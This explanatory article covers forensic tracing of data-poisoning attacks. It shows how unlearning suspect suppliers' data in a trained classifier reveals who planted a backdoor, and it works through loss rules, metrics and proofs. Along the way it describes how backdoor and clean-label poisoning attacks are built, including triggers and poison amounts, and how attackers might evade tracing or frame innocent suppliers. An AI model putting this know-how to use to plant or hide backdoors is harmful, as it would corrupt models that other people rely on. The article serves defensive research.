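# Tracing poisoned training data by unlearning it

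## Data poisoning and the investigation that follows an attack

In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model makes errors the attacker chose. Poison traceback traces such an error to the training examples that caused it and to whoever supplied them. Some traceback methods make the model forget one part of its training data at a time and check whether the error weakens.

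Suppose a company buys photographs from ten suppliers to train a road-sign classifier. One supplier adds a small yellow square to some pictures of stop signs and labels them as speed-limit signs. The trained model passes its tests on ordinary photographs, so the company installs it in cars. Months later, a car drives through a junction without stopping because somebody has stuck a yellow note on the stop sign. The engineers have the car's photograph of the sign and the model's wrong answer, but they don't know which of the ten suppliers is responsible.

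Researchers have demonstrated the weakness in this story. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign detector that reliably recognised triggers such as a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign, while its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by less than 1%. Their attacker was a firm hired to train the model. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) used the same method with a weaker attacker, who can add training data but cannot control the training.

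A contributor is a person or organisation that supplied part of the training data. A poisoned example is a training example that someone inserted or altered to make the model misbehave. A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's answer whenever an input carries a certain pattern, called the trigger. The road-sign model learned a backdoor from its bad supplier, and the trigger is the yellow square. The investigation starts from the attack event, which is the observed input together with the wrong output.

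### The attacks

The supplier in the example carried out a dirty-label attack, which changes labels as well as pictures. Anyone who looks at the poisoned photographs can see a stop sign with the wrong label. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters the inputs slightly and leaves the labels correct, so a person checking the data finds little. Some attacks use no trigger and aim at one particular input, or a small group of similar inputs, which the attacker never has to modify. The following attacks recur in the research on traceback.

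| Attack | Labels | Trigger | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | dirty | yes | Adds a fixed pattern to ordinary examples and gives them the target label |
| Trojan | dirty | yes | Does the same with a pattern optimised to make the backdoor stronger |
| Physical backdoor | dirty | yes | Uses photographs of people wearing an everyday object, such as sunglasses, as the trigger |
| Subpopulation | dirty | no | Mislabels training examples that resemble a small cluster of inputs, so that the model errs on that cluster |
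| Bullseye Polytope | clean | no | Perturbs training pictures so that they surround one chosen input in the model's internal representation |
| Witches' Brew | clean | no | Perturbs training pictures so that they push the model's parameters in the direction that misclassifies one chosen input |
| Sleeper Agent | clean | yes | Adapts Witches' Brew to plant a backdoor |
| Explanation-guided malware backdoor | clean | yes | Finds the file features that weigh most towards a verdict of "harmless" and uses them as the trigger |

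The attacks need very different amounts of poisoned data. In *UTrace*, Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) ran four of them on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small images in ten classes. They used 2,500 poisoned examples for BadNets, 1,000 for the subpopulation attack, and 500 each for Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent. If ten contributors hold equal shares, 2,500 examples are half of one contributor's data and 500 are a tenth.

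Physical backdoors need more poisoned data. Wenger and colleagues photographed ten volunteers with seven objects that served as triggers, and found that the attacker had to control 15 to 25% of the training data, though their dataset was very small. With a quarter of the data poisoned, six of the seven objects fooled one of their face-recognition models at least 98% of the time, while its accuracy on clean photographs stayed at 98% or above. Earrings succeeded only 69% of the time, because the models relied little on the edge of the face.

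### Prevention and forensics

Most research on poisoning is about prevention. A defender filters the training data, trains in a way that limits the influence of odd examples, or inspects the finished model for signs of a backdoor. The defender does this before anyone has seen an attack, and so has to guess what poison looks like. Wenger and colleagues tested four leading defences of the time against physical backdoors, and none worked as expected, mainly because they rely on poisoned and clean inputs producing different activity inside the model. An attacker can also bypass a good filter, for example by breaking into the server after the filtering and before the training, as Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) describe in *Poison Forensics*.

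Forensics begins after prevention has failed, when the investigator has evidence that no filter had, an input that triggered the hidden rule. Shan and colleagues, who framed traceback as a problem for deep neural networks, expect two benefits from it. The company can drop the bad supplier or repair the breached server, and the risk of identification may deter future attackers, since they would have to escape every investigation. Shan and colleagues argue for the deterrent effect by analogy with other kinds of computer crime, and their experiments do not test it.

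In 2022 Shan and colleagues knew of no effective defence against the physical backdoor. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) have since proposed a way to detect such a backdoor and guess its trigger. On a compromised network, the method's five best guesses included the right object 74% of the time, against 56% for a brute-force search. A company could use this method to learn that green sunglasses are the trigger, but it would still not know who supplied the photographs.

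### What the attacker can do and what the investigator holds

Shan and colleagues assume that attackers can modify any data they control, up to half of the training set, but no other part of the training pipeline. They also assume that attackers know an investigation may follow and try to evade it. Rose and colleagues likewise assume that a minority of contributors is malicious, and that the attacker fully knows the training algorithm and the tracing method.

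The investigator works for the model's owner or for a third party that the owner trusts, and is assumed to hold:

- the trained model, with its parameters and architecture, and the procedure that produced it;
- the training data, or a record of the training that can stand in for them;
- provenance logs, which connect each example to the contributor who supplied it;
- the attack event, meaning the exact input and the wrong output.

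In practice, an investigator may lack the training data or records of where it came from. Rose and colleagues consider institutions, for instance in healthcare or finance, that train a model together without showing one another their records. By the time of an attack, a contributor may have left or may have had to delete the data under privacy law. Their method therefore has the model's owners keep saved versions of the model and compressed gradients (a gradient is the direction in which an example pushes the parameters). Trustworthy records of where training data came from are even harder to secure. Shan and colleagues call them an open problem, and without them an investigator can identify poisoned pictures but may not be able to tell who supplied them.

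The investigator does not know what type of attack took place, how much of the data is bad, or whether other attack events occurred. The error may not come from poisoning. Models also make ordinary mistakes, and in an evasion attack someone manipulates the input to a clean model.

### The counterfactual question

Tracing by unlearning tests one group of training data at a time to find out whether the model would still make the error if it had never been trained on that group. *D* is the whole training set, *D*₁ is the suspect group, *F* is the model trained on all of *D*, and *F*⁻ is the model trained on *D* without *D*₁. The attack event is the input *x*ₐ with the wrong answer *y*ₐ. The investigator compares how strongly *F* and *F*⁻ predict *y*ₐ when given *x*ₐ.

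The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, ℓ. If the model assigns an answer probability *p*, the loss on that answer is −ln *p*, which is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and large when *p* is close to 0.

| Probability of the answer | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 4.61 | 6.91 |

The loss here is measured against the attacker's answer, which turns the ordinary reading around. During training a low loss is good news. In an investigation a low loss means that the backdoor is working, and a rise in the loss means that it has weakened. Shan and colleagues clear a group of data when

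ℓ(*F*(*x*ₐ), *y*ₐ) ≥ ℓ(*F*⁻(*x*ₐ), *y*ₐ),

that is, when the model without the group is at least as sure of the wrong answer as before. In their BadNets experiment on CIFAR-10 the average loss on the attack event was 0.09 for the original model. It fell to 0.02 when they took out an innocent group and rose to 6.91 when they took out a poisoned one. In probabilities, the model went from about 91% for the attacker's answer to 98% in the innocent case, and to roughly one in a thousand in the poisoned case. BadNets is an easy attack to trace, and the gap is not always so wide.

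### Retraining and approximate unlearning

The direct way to obtain *F*⁻ is to leave out the suspect group and retrain from scratch. This is reasonable for a single suspicion about a small model, but impractical when there are many suspicions to test. Poisoned examples work together, and each one contributes so little that the investigator learns almost nothing by leaving out one picture at a time. The investigator has to test groups, and 50,000 pictures form 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible groups, a number with more than 15,000 digits. Testing whole contributors reduces this to 1,023 combinations for ten contributors, or to ten if only one of them can be guilty, but every test still requires a full training run. Training also involves chance, so two runs on the same data can end with different parameters, and a small change in the loss may have nothing to do with the missing group.

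Unlearning can remove the influence of training data from a model with less computation than retraining from scratch. Researchers developed it largely in response to privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which let people demand the erasure of their data. A model trained on that data keeps traces of it even after the files are deleted. *Machine Unlearning*, a survey by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), divides the methods into exact unlearning, which speeds up retraining on the remaining data, and approximate unlearning, which changes the existing model's parameters directly. Both aim to produce a model indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch on the remaining data. Plain retraining is the simplest exact method and the standard for judging the others.

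Tracing mostly relies on approximate unlearning. Shan and colleagues continue training the existing model and, on the suspect examples only, push it towards a no-knowledge label, which gives every class equal probability. This takes considerably less computation than retraining. Rose and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model for 30 passes over the data and spent five passes on unlearning each contributor. However, approximate unlearning does not guarantee that the altered model behaves like one retrained without the suspect examples, so the investigator gets only an estimate of how the retrained model would behave.

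### Measuring whether the right contributors stand accused

Suppose that two of ten contributors, A to J, supplied poison: C and G. The investigator scores all ten and ranks G first, A second and C third. The accuracy of the accusations then depends on how far down the ranking the investigator goes.

| Accused | Precision | Recall (true-positive rate) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 8 |
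| G and A | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 8 |
| G, A and C | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 8 |

Precision is the share of flagged training examples that are poisoned. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of poisoned examples that are flagged. The false-positive rate is the share of clean examples that are flagged.

Two other measures need no cut-off. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each guilty name in the list. With G in first place (precision 1) and C in third (precision 2/3), it is 0.83. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first guilty name, so here it is 1. If A had come first and G second, the average precision would be 0.58 and the reciprocal rank 0.5. Mean average precision and mean reciprocal rank are the averages of these figures over many attack events. With one guilty contributor among ten, a random ranking scores about 0.29 on both,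 which is the baseline for judging a reported score of 0.5 or 0.6.

To accuse a contributor, an investigator needs a score threshold, which has to be set without knowing who is guilty. Rose and colleagues trained models on clean data, collected the models' ordinary mistakes, and set the threshold so that only 0.1% of the innocent contributors in those cases would exceed it. They then reported the true-positive rate on real attacks under that threshold, which is a much stricter test than ranking. When one of ten contributors carried out BadNets, the unlearning score ranked the guilty one first every time, a mean average precision of 1.0. But applying the threshold also led to accusations against 2.47% of the innocent contributors, about 25 times the intended rate. With nine innocent contributors per case, that is about two wrongful accusations in every nine investigations.

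Shan and colleagues report precision and recall over training examples, whereas Rose and colleagues count contributors. The difference matters because high precision over examples does not by itself protect honest contributors. If a tool flags 5,000 pictures with a precision of 99.5%, 25 of them are clean, and these may come from several honest contributors. An investigator still needs a rule for how many flagged pictures justify naming someone.

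Both groups consider false accusations the most important error to avoid, and Rose and colleagues point to the legal consequences for an innocent contributor. After a wrong accusation, an honest supplier can lose its contract while the attacker keeps supplying data, whereas missing the attacker leaves the company about where it was before the investigation. Shan and colleagues also warn of "false flag" attacks, in which an attacker builds an attack event so that the trace leads to an innocent supplier. They think this would be harder than an ordinary attack because it requires access to the training data, but they did not test it. They want a person to confirm the result before anyone makes a lasting decision.

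## How a trained model is made to forget a suspect group

Suppose the engineers with the faulty road-sign model want to use Shan and colleagues' method to test the fourth of their ten suppliers.

1. The engineers choose the suspect group *D*₁, here every picture from supplier four.
2. They replace the label of each picture in the group with the no-knowledge label. If there are ten classes, this label gives each of them a probability of 10%. The pictures themselves stay as they were, yellow squares included.
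3. They copy the model and fine-tune the copy, which means that they continue its training for a short time. The training data are the relabelled group and all the other pictures, which keep their original labels.
4. They show the fine-tuned copy the photograph from the attack event and compute its loss on "speed limit".
5. They compare this loss with the original model's loss. For supplier five they start again from the original model and the full training set.

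Shan and colleagues apply the same test to clusters of similar examples instead of suppliers. The attack event is not used until the fourth step, so a company could prepare ten altered models, one for each supplier, before any attack event occurs. Each new attack event then requires only one prediction per supplier.

### The unlearning objective

The fine-tuning looks for the parameters *θ* that minimise

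∑ ℓ(*F*(*x*), NULL) + ∑ ℓ(*F*(*x*), *y*),

where the first sum runs over the examples in *D*₁ and the second over all the other training examples. NULL is the no-knowledge label, *y* is an example's original label and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss.

The first sum trains the model to be unsure about the suspect group. It compares the model's output for each picture with the no-knowledge label, so the loss is the average of −ln *p* over all the classes, where *p* is the probability the model gives a class. With ten classes, the loss is lowest, at 2.30, when the model gives each class 10%. A model that gives one class 99% and splits the rest evenly has a loss of 6.12. Fine-tuning therefore lowers the probability of whichever class the model is sure of and raises the others. This happens for clean and poisoned pictures of a stop sign alike, so the investigator doesn't need to know which pictures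 in the group are bad.

The second sum is the ordinary training loss on everything else. Without it, the model could minimize the first sum by assigning 10% probability to every class for every picture, and the loss on the attack event would rise whichever group the investigator chose. Each example counts once, so if supplier four provided a tenth of the data, nine-tenths of the terms help preserve the model's existing behavior.

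If the poison lies outside *D*₁, the second sum also keeps the attacker's label, "speed limit", on the poisoned examples, so every pass over the data trains the backdoor a little further.

### Why Shan and colleagues gave up the privacy guarantee

Some unlearning methods come with a proof of how thoroughly they have removed the data. Shan and colleagues rejected these methods because they need a lot of computation and their performance falls quickly as more examples have to be removed. A deletion request under privacy law usually covers only a few examples, but a tracing method begins by splitting the whole training set in two, so its first test may have to remove tens of thousands.

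An investigator also doesn't need unlearning to remove every trace of a group's data from the model, which privacy would require. The loss on one particular input only has to change clearly more when a poisoned group is unlearned than when an innocent one is. Shan and colleagues call their version "functional" unlearning for this reason.

### Teaching ignorance and never having seen the data

A model retrained without supplier four's pictures would still classify most of that supplier's honest pictures correctly, because it would have learned stop signs from the other nine suppliers. The no-knowledge label trains the model to be unsure about those pictures, while the second sum trains it to be sure about very similar ones. If the group is innocent, the two sums conflict, and the model may get worse at its ordinary task. Retraining would cause much less damage.

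The difference is larger for poisoned pictures. Retraining would leave out the yellow squares, so the model would never learn the backdoor and would most likely output "stop sign". In the unlearning test, the squares are still in the training data, and the relabelled pictures teach the model a new rule, that a square makes all classes equally likely. This rule contradicts the backdoor and so weakens it.

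Rose and colleagues consider this gap large enough for an attacker to exploit, but they also found that it can help the investigator. When several contributors supply the same poison, the relabelled examples from one of them also counteract the others' copies, whereas retraining without that contributor may leave the backdoor intact.

### A fixed budget of updates

Fine-tuning changes the model in small steps, and the investigator has to decide when to stop. The learning rate sets the size of each step, and an epoch is one pass over the training data. Rose and colleagues used the following settings to test unlearning on four small classifiers.

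| Data | Epochs of original training | Starting learning rate | Epochs of unlearning | Learning rate of unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (pictures) | 30 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.0001 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) | 30 | 0.001 | 5 | 0.0001 |
| EMBER (features of Windows programs) | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 5 | 0.00002 | 1 | 0.000005 |

They describe these as reasonable fine-tuning settings for each task. Shan and colleagues kept the original training settings and do not report the number of epochs.

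On CIFAR-10, five epochs are about 3,900 updates at the original batch size of 64 images. Testing ten contributors takes 50 epochs, more than the 30 used to train the model. Retraining ten models from scratch would take 300, so unlearning saves five-sixths of the work. The saving is nine-tenths on EMBER and four-fifths on SST-2.

The unlearning score is the loss on the attack event when the budget runs out. Because every group gets the same budget, the score measures a rate in a limited sense: it records how far the loss moves in a fixed number of updates. It leaves out how the loss got there. Suppose that two groups produced these losses (the numbers are invented):

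| Epochs of unlearning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with group A | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Loss with group B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

An investigator who stops after one epoch finds group A far more suspicious than the other group, but one who stops after five gives both the same score. After very little unlearning, neither loss has changed, and after a great deal, the damage to the model's ordinary performance can start to affect the loss for innocent groups too.

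The whole curve might therefore be more informative than its last point, but Shan and colleagues and Rose and colleagues both take only one reading, after the fine-tuning. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for auditing models whose training data must stay secret. It describes unlearning one contributor at a time for a small number of epochs "until sufficient differences are detectable", which is a stopping rule, not a score based on the curve's shape. Rose and colleagues suggest speed as a possible reason the unlearning score worked far better on one malware backdoor than on another, but they did not plot the loss during unlearning to check.

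### Reading the loss

The table sets the BadNets losses on CIFAR-10 beside those that Shan and colleagues report for Bullseye Polytope, with the matching probabilities in brackets.

| Attack | Original model | After unlearning an innocent cluster | After unlearning a poisoned cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.09 (91%) | 0.02 (98%) | 6.91 (0.1%) |
| Bullseye Polytope | 0.61 (54%) | 0.39 (68%) | 8.81 (0.015%) |

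Bullseye Polytope is a harder case than BadNets. By default, it poisons 0.01% of the training set, or about five pictures out of 50,000, compared with 5,000 for BadNets. The attack uses no backdoor, and the original model is only slightly more likely than not to give the wrong answer. Unlearning the poisoned cluster still reduces the probability of that answer to about one in 6,700.

Unlearning an innocent cluster lowers the loss slightly, by 0.07 for BadNets and 0.22 for Bullseye Polytope, while unlearning a poisoned cluster raises it by 6.82 and 8.20 respectively. The losses after unlearning a poisoned cluster vary between attack events, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.81, but this variation is small compared with the rise.

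The loss also rises further than it would if the fine-tuned model had no information about the right class. If the model gave each of the ten classes a probability of 10% on the attack event, the loss would be 2.30. A loss of 6.91 or 8.81 means it gives the attacker's answer almost no probability. Presumably the correctly labelled examples in the second sum push the model's prediction back towards the input's true class, although Shan and colleagues do not examine this.

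Small losses need more care, because the loss can change a hundredfold while the prediction barely changes. A loss of 0.0001 gives the attacker's answer a probability of 99.99%, and a loss of 0.01 still gives it 99%. Rose and colleagues ran into this with BadNets. When they unlearned innocent contributors, the loss on the attack event ranged over several orders of magnitude, and they blame this spread for the wrongful accusations their threshold produced. An investigator who compares contributors should therefore look at the probabilities as well as the ratio of the losses.

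### The decision rule

Shan and colleagues clear a group if unlearning it does not raise the loss on the attack event, and they use the fine-tuned copy in place of the retrained model *F*⁻. Their paper introduces the formula for this rule by describing removal that "does not increase the attack confidence level", which reverses the direction. The formula and the argument around it require that the confidence does not fall.

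Under the rule, removing innocent data should strengthen the attack, because the poison then makes up more of what is left. If 5,000 of 50,000 pictures are poisoned, the share is 10%. Removing 5,000 innocent pictures raises it to 11.1% and leaves fewer clean examples to counteract the poisoned ones.

Shan and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised case in which training always finds the best possible model. Let α be the share of clean data in the full training set and α⁻ the share after the removal. Let *L*(*F*) and *L*(*F*⁻) be the average losses of the original and the retrained model on poisoned inputs, measured against the attacker's answers. Each model fits its own mixture of clean and poisoned data at least as well as the other model does. Writing this down for both mixtures and combining the two inequalities gives

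(α − α⁻) × (*L*(*F*) − *L*(*F*⁻)) ≥ 0.

If the group was innocent, α is larger than α⁻, so *L*(*F*⁻) cannot be larger than *L*(*F*), which means the attack gets stronger or stays the same. Conversely, if the loss falls, the share of poison in the remaining data cannot have fallen. If the loss doesn't change, the product is zero and the share of poison could have risen or fallen, but the rule still clears the group.

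A group that the rule clears can still contain poison. Suppose that 5,000 of 50,000 pictures are poisoned, and an investigator tests a group of 20,000 that contains 400 of them. Removing the group leaves 4,600 poisoned pictures among 30,000, which raises the poisoned share from 10% to 15.3%. The attack gets stronger, so the rule clears the group. In *Traceback of Data Poisoning Attacks in Neural Networks*, an earlier version of the work, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) concluded that a group that passes the test does not contain poison the attack needs. In the published version, they conclude only that the group is "less responsible" than the rest of the data. The cleared clusters in their experiments contained only clean examples, which they credit to their clustering method.

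The proof concerns retraining and an average over all poisoned inputs, whereas the investigator has a fine-tuned model and usually a single attack event. A second theorem covers gradient descent on a finite dataset, but it assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have.

The loss might also fall after innocent data are unlearned because the fine-tuning trains the backdoor for longer. When the suspect group is innocent, all the poison is in the second sum, so this extra training alone could lower the loss, whatever happens to the share of poison. An investigator could test this by fine-tuning a copy for the same number of updates with no group relabelled, and using its loss as the baseline. Shan and colleagues compare with the original model instead. This makes little difference for the large rises in their experiments, but it could matter for a group whose unlearning barely changes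 the loss.

Sometimes the rule clears neither half of the training set. Shan and colleagues take this as a sign that nobody poisoned the data. When a clean model misclassifies an input, either by ordinary mistake or because someone manipulated the input, the error depends on fine details of what the model learned from all its data, so unlearning any large part should disturb it. They tested 100 attack events for each combination of four manipulation methods and five datasets, plus 100 ordinary mistakes per dataset, and the method never mistook one for poisoning. The inference can fail if the poison ends up in both halves, because unlearning either half may then weaken the attack. The investigator would then mistake the attack for an ordinary error, which Shan and colleagues name as one aim of an attacker who disguises poisoned examples as clean ones.

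## Why unlearning poisoned data should raise the loss, and by how much

The inequality behind the decision rule, (α − α⁻) × (*L*(*F*) − *L*(*F*⁻)) ≥ 0, limits the direction in which the loss can move but not the size of a rise. Rose and colleagues analyse a different model, which gives a figure for the rise, but that figure is far below the losses that Shan and colleagues measured.

### What the theorems assume

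Shan and colleagues assume that clean and poisoned data come from two fixed probability distributions, and that removing a group changes only the clean share, from α to α⁻. The proof uses the conditions that *F* is the best model for its mixture and *F*⁻ is the best model for its own. Multiplying the first condition by α⁻ and the second by α cancels the losses on clean data, leaving only the losses on poisoned inputs. The proof holds for any loss function and any training algorithm that finds the best classifier.

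The assumption about the two distributions requires the remaining clean data to resemble the original clean data in everything but quantity. That holds if the investigator removes a random tenth of the clean pictures. It may not hold if the investigator removes a cluster of similar pictures, or the pictures from a supplier who photographs only speed-limit signs, because that also changes what kinds of clean pictures are left.

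The second theorem, for gradient descent on a finite dataset, needs more than a convex loss. The possible classifiers must form a bounded convex set, and the loss must be Lipschitz, which means that a small change in the parameters can change it only by a proportionate amount. Training then ends within some error of the best possible loss, ε for *F* and ε⁻ for *F*⁻, and both errors shrink as the dataset grows. The inequality becomes

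(α − α⁻) × (*L*(*F*) − *L*(*F*⁻)) ≥ −(αε⁻ + α⁻ε).

A fall in the loss now rules out a drop in the share of poison only if it exceeds (αε⁻ + α⁻ε) / |α − α⁻|. If both errors are 0.01 and the investigator has removed all the poison, which made up 10% of the data, the theorem still allows the loss to fall by up to 0.19. The investigator cannot calculate this margin because it depends on how much the share of poison changed, which is what they are trying to find out.

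Neither theorem gives a reason to expect the loss to rise when the unlearned group contains poisoned data, since a flexible network can learn the backdoor from any mixture that still contains some poison. In approximate unlearning, the no-knowledge labels are the reason to expect a rise.

### A mixture with some labels replaced

Rose and colleagues work out the effect of this relabelling without modelling learning. They assume in effect that the model's output for an input matches the proportions of that input's labels in the data.

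| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *μ*c and *μ*p | the distributions of clean and of poisoned data |
| α | the clean share of the training data, so that poison makes up 1 − α |
| β | the share of the training data that the investigator unlearns, smaller than both α and 1 − α |
| *C* | the number of classes |
| *p* | the probability of the attacker's answer for the attack event's input, according to the poisoned data |

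If the investigator unlearns poisoned data, the training distribution becomes

α *μ*c + β *μ*p′ + (1 − α − β) *μ*p,

where the prime marks data that now carry the no-knowledge label. If the investigator unlearns the same amount of clean data, it becomes

(α − β) *μ*c + β *μ*c′ + (1 − α) *μ*p.

By Bayes' theorem, the probability of an answer for a given input is a weighted average over the three parts of the mixture. The weight of each part is its share of the data multiplied by how often the input occurs in it. A yellow square never occurs on a clean picture, so for a backdoor the clean parts have a weight of zero. When the investigator unlearns poison, a share of 1 − α − β still gives the attacker's answer with probability *p*, and a share of β gives it with probability 1/*C*. Dividing by the total, 1 − α, gives

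[(1 − α − β) *p* + β/*C*] / (1 − α) = *p* + [β/(1 − α)] (1/*C* − *p*).

When the investigator unlearns clean data, all the poison keeps its labels and the probability stays at *p*.

The fraction β/(1 − α) is the share of the poison that the investigator unlearns. If four suppliers contributed equal amounts of poison and the investigator unlearns one supplier's data, the fraction is a quarter. With ten classes, this lowers the probability from *p* = 0.999 to 0.774 and raises the loss from 0.001 to about 0.26. If *p* = 0.15, the probability falls only to 0.1375, and the loss rises from 1.90 to 1.98. The table gives the loss for other shares.

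| Share of the poison unlearned | none | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if *p* = 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 2.30 |
| Loss if *p* = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 1.20 | 2.30 |
| Loss if *p* = 0.15 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.93 | 1.98 | 2.08 | 2.30 |

### When the signal is weak

According to Rose and colleagues, the formula implies two conditions under which the signal is weak. One is that the investigator unlearns too little of the poison. The signal depends on the share of the poison that is unlearned, regardless of how much of the training set is poisoned. A supplier who contributed all 500 poisoned pictures in a set of 50,000 should be as easy to expose as one who contributed all 5,000, provided the attack works equally well. The signal weakens when the poison comes from many suppliers, because each contributed only a small part of it.

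The signal is also weak if *p*, the probability of the attacker's answer, is not far above the uniform value of 1/*C*. An attack can still succeed then. If the model gives the attacker's answer 15% and spreads the other 85% evenly over nine classes, each of those classes gets 9.4%, so the attacker's answer is still the most likely. Replacing a 15% label with a 10% label makes little difference. Rose and colleagues used this in an attack that adds random labels to the poison.

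They point out that even a small drop in probability can mean a large difference in loss for a confident backdoor. This is much truer of the ratio between the losses before and after unlearning than of the absolute difference. When the investigator unlearns a quarter of the poison, the loss rises by 0.255 for *p* = 0.999 and by 0.087 for *p* = 0.15, so the first rise is about three times the second. But the confident backdoor's loss grows more than 250-fold, while the other's grows by less than 5%. A loss of 0.26 is easy to see if unlearning an innocent supplier's data leaves the loss below 0.01. To see a rise from 1.90 to 1.98, the investigator needs the losses for innocent suppliers to stay within a few per cent of one another.

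The loss after unlearning also depends on the number of classes. EMBER, the collection of Windows programs, has only two, harmless and malicious. Unlearning a quarter of the poison there would raise the loss of a backdoor with *p* = 0.999 to 0.13, about half the figure for ten classes. The rise is smaller because the no-knowledge label for two classes still gives the attacker's answer a probability of 50%.

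### The model against the measurements

Under the formula, the attacker's answer keeps a probability of at least 1/*C* however much of the poison the investigator unlearns, so the loss cannot exceed ln *C*, which is 2.30 for ten classes. Shan and colleagues measured 6.91 for BadNets on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. This equals ln 1,000, the limit for ImageNet, a collection of pictures in 1,000 classes that they used in other experiments, but they report it for CIFAR-10. Their 8.81 for Bullseye Polytope, also on CIFAR-10, exceeds both limits.

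Bullseye Polytope has no trigger, so inputs like the attack event also occur in clean data, and the simple formula does not apply. The full version, in which clean data count towards the average but never carry the attacker's answer, has a higher ceiling. For an attack event that starts at the measured loss of 0.61, it allows at most 2.91. It also predicts that unlearning clean data helps the attack slightly, because some clean pictures with the right label, once unlearned, give the attacker's answer a 10% chance. Shan and colleagues did measure a fall in the loss, but it fell to 0.39, while the predicted loss could fall only to 0.53 even if the investigator unlearned all the clean data. For BadNets, the model predicts no change when the investigator unlearns an innocent cluster, but the loss fell from 0.09 to 0.02.

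The model mainly leaves out a network's ability to apply what it learned from clean data to triggered inputs. The mixture treats each input separately, so with the poison gone it contains no information about a stop sign with a yellow square. A network uses the same parameters for every picture and has been trained on thousands of ordinary stop signs. Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, removed most of the poison from CIFAR-10 and retrained. The new networks classified triggered pictures about as well as a network trained without any poison.

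This can explain losses well above 2.30. If a network assigns 99% probability to the true class and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the nine others, the attacker's answer gets 0.11% and the loss is 6.80, close to the BadNets figure.

However, the no-knowledge labels work against this result, because if the network learned to give all ten classes equal probability for every picture with a yellow square, the loss would stop rising at 2.30. For the explanation to hold, the network must treat the attack event more like the clean pictures of its true class than like the relabelled poison. Shan and colleagues report only the loss on the attacker's answer. The probabilities for all ten classes would show whether the remaining probability went to the true class.

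The model can also overestimate the rise in loss, because it assumes that the relabelling takes full effect, and fine-tuning may stop long before that. *Position* (2026), a paper that criticises loose use of the term "machine unlearning" for language models, cites 2025 experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which the data to be forgotten were all poison. Across several attacks and model architectures, existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the behaviour that the poison had caused. Tracing can tolerate some incomplete unlearning because it only compares groups.

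### How fast the loss starts to rise

The mixture model describes completed unlearning, but investigators stop after a few epochs. Neither group of researchers derives how fast the loss should start to rise. The calculation below does so for a simplified network. It is new and unpublished, and no experiment has tested it. It relies on a first-order approximation that Garima, Liu and colleagues used in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) to measure how single training examples influence a prediction.

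Let *g* be the gradient of the loss on the attack event, and let *h* be the no-knowledge gradient of the suspect group, which is the gradient of the first sum in the unlearning objective. One small update with step size η changes the parameters by −η*h*. The loss on the attack event therefore changes by approximately

−η (*g* · *h*),

where the dot stands for the inner product. If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, the inner product is negative and unlearning the group raises the loss.

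The approximation has an error of order η², which *Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (2022) considers reasonable for small steps. It also assumes plain gradient descent. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that the current gradients directly determine the update only if there is no momentum, a common addition that carries over part of the previous updates. Rose and colleagues trained their models with momentum. If the original model already fits its training data, the second sum of the objective adds little at the start because its gradient is close to zero.

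The last layer of a typical classifier multiplies a picture's features, the numbers that the earlier layers compute from it, by a matrix of weights. The softmax function then turns the results into probabilities. Suppose that the features stay fixed and only this matrix changes. Write φₐ and φᵢ for the features of the attack event and of a picture *i* in the suspect group, and *q*ₐ and *q*ᵢ for the model's probabilities on them. Unlearning picture *i* then changes the loss on the attack event by about

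η × (φₐ · φᵢ) × [*q*ᵢ(*y*ₐ) − *q*ₐ · *q*ᵢ],

where *q*ᵢ(*y*ₐ) is the probability of the attacker's answer on picture *i*. The no-knowledge label has cancelled out, because it treats every class alike and the attack event's gradient sums to zero over the classes. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) and *Janus-MOPD* (2026), which study how training on one input changes the predictions on another, break down a single update in a similar way, into a softmax term, a measure of similarity between the two inputs and the gradient of the update.

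The product φₐ · φᵢ, called the feature overlap, is usually positive because many networks set negative features to zero. If the model is nearly certain of the label it was trained to give each picture, the bracket takes a simple form, where *p* is the model's probability for the attacker's answer on the attack event.

| Picture unlearned | Value of the bracket | Effect on the attack loss |
|---|---|---|
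| Poisoned, with the attacker's label | 1 − *p* | rises |
| Clean, from the attacker's target class | 1 − *p* | rises |
| Clean, from another class | minus the model's probability for that class on the attack event | falls slightly |

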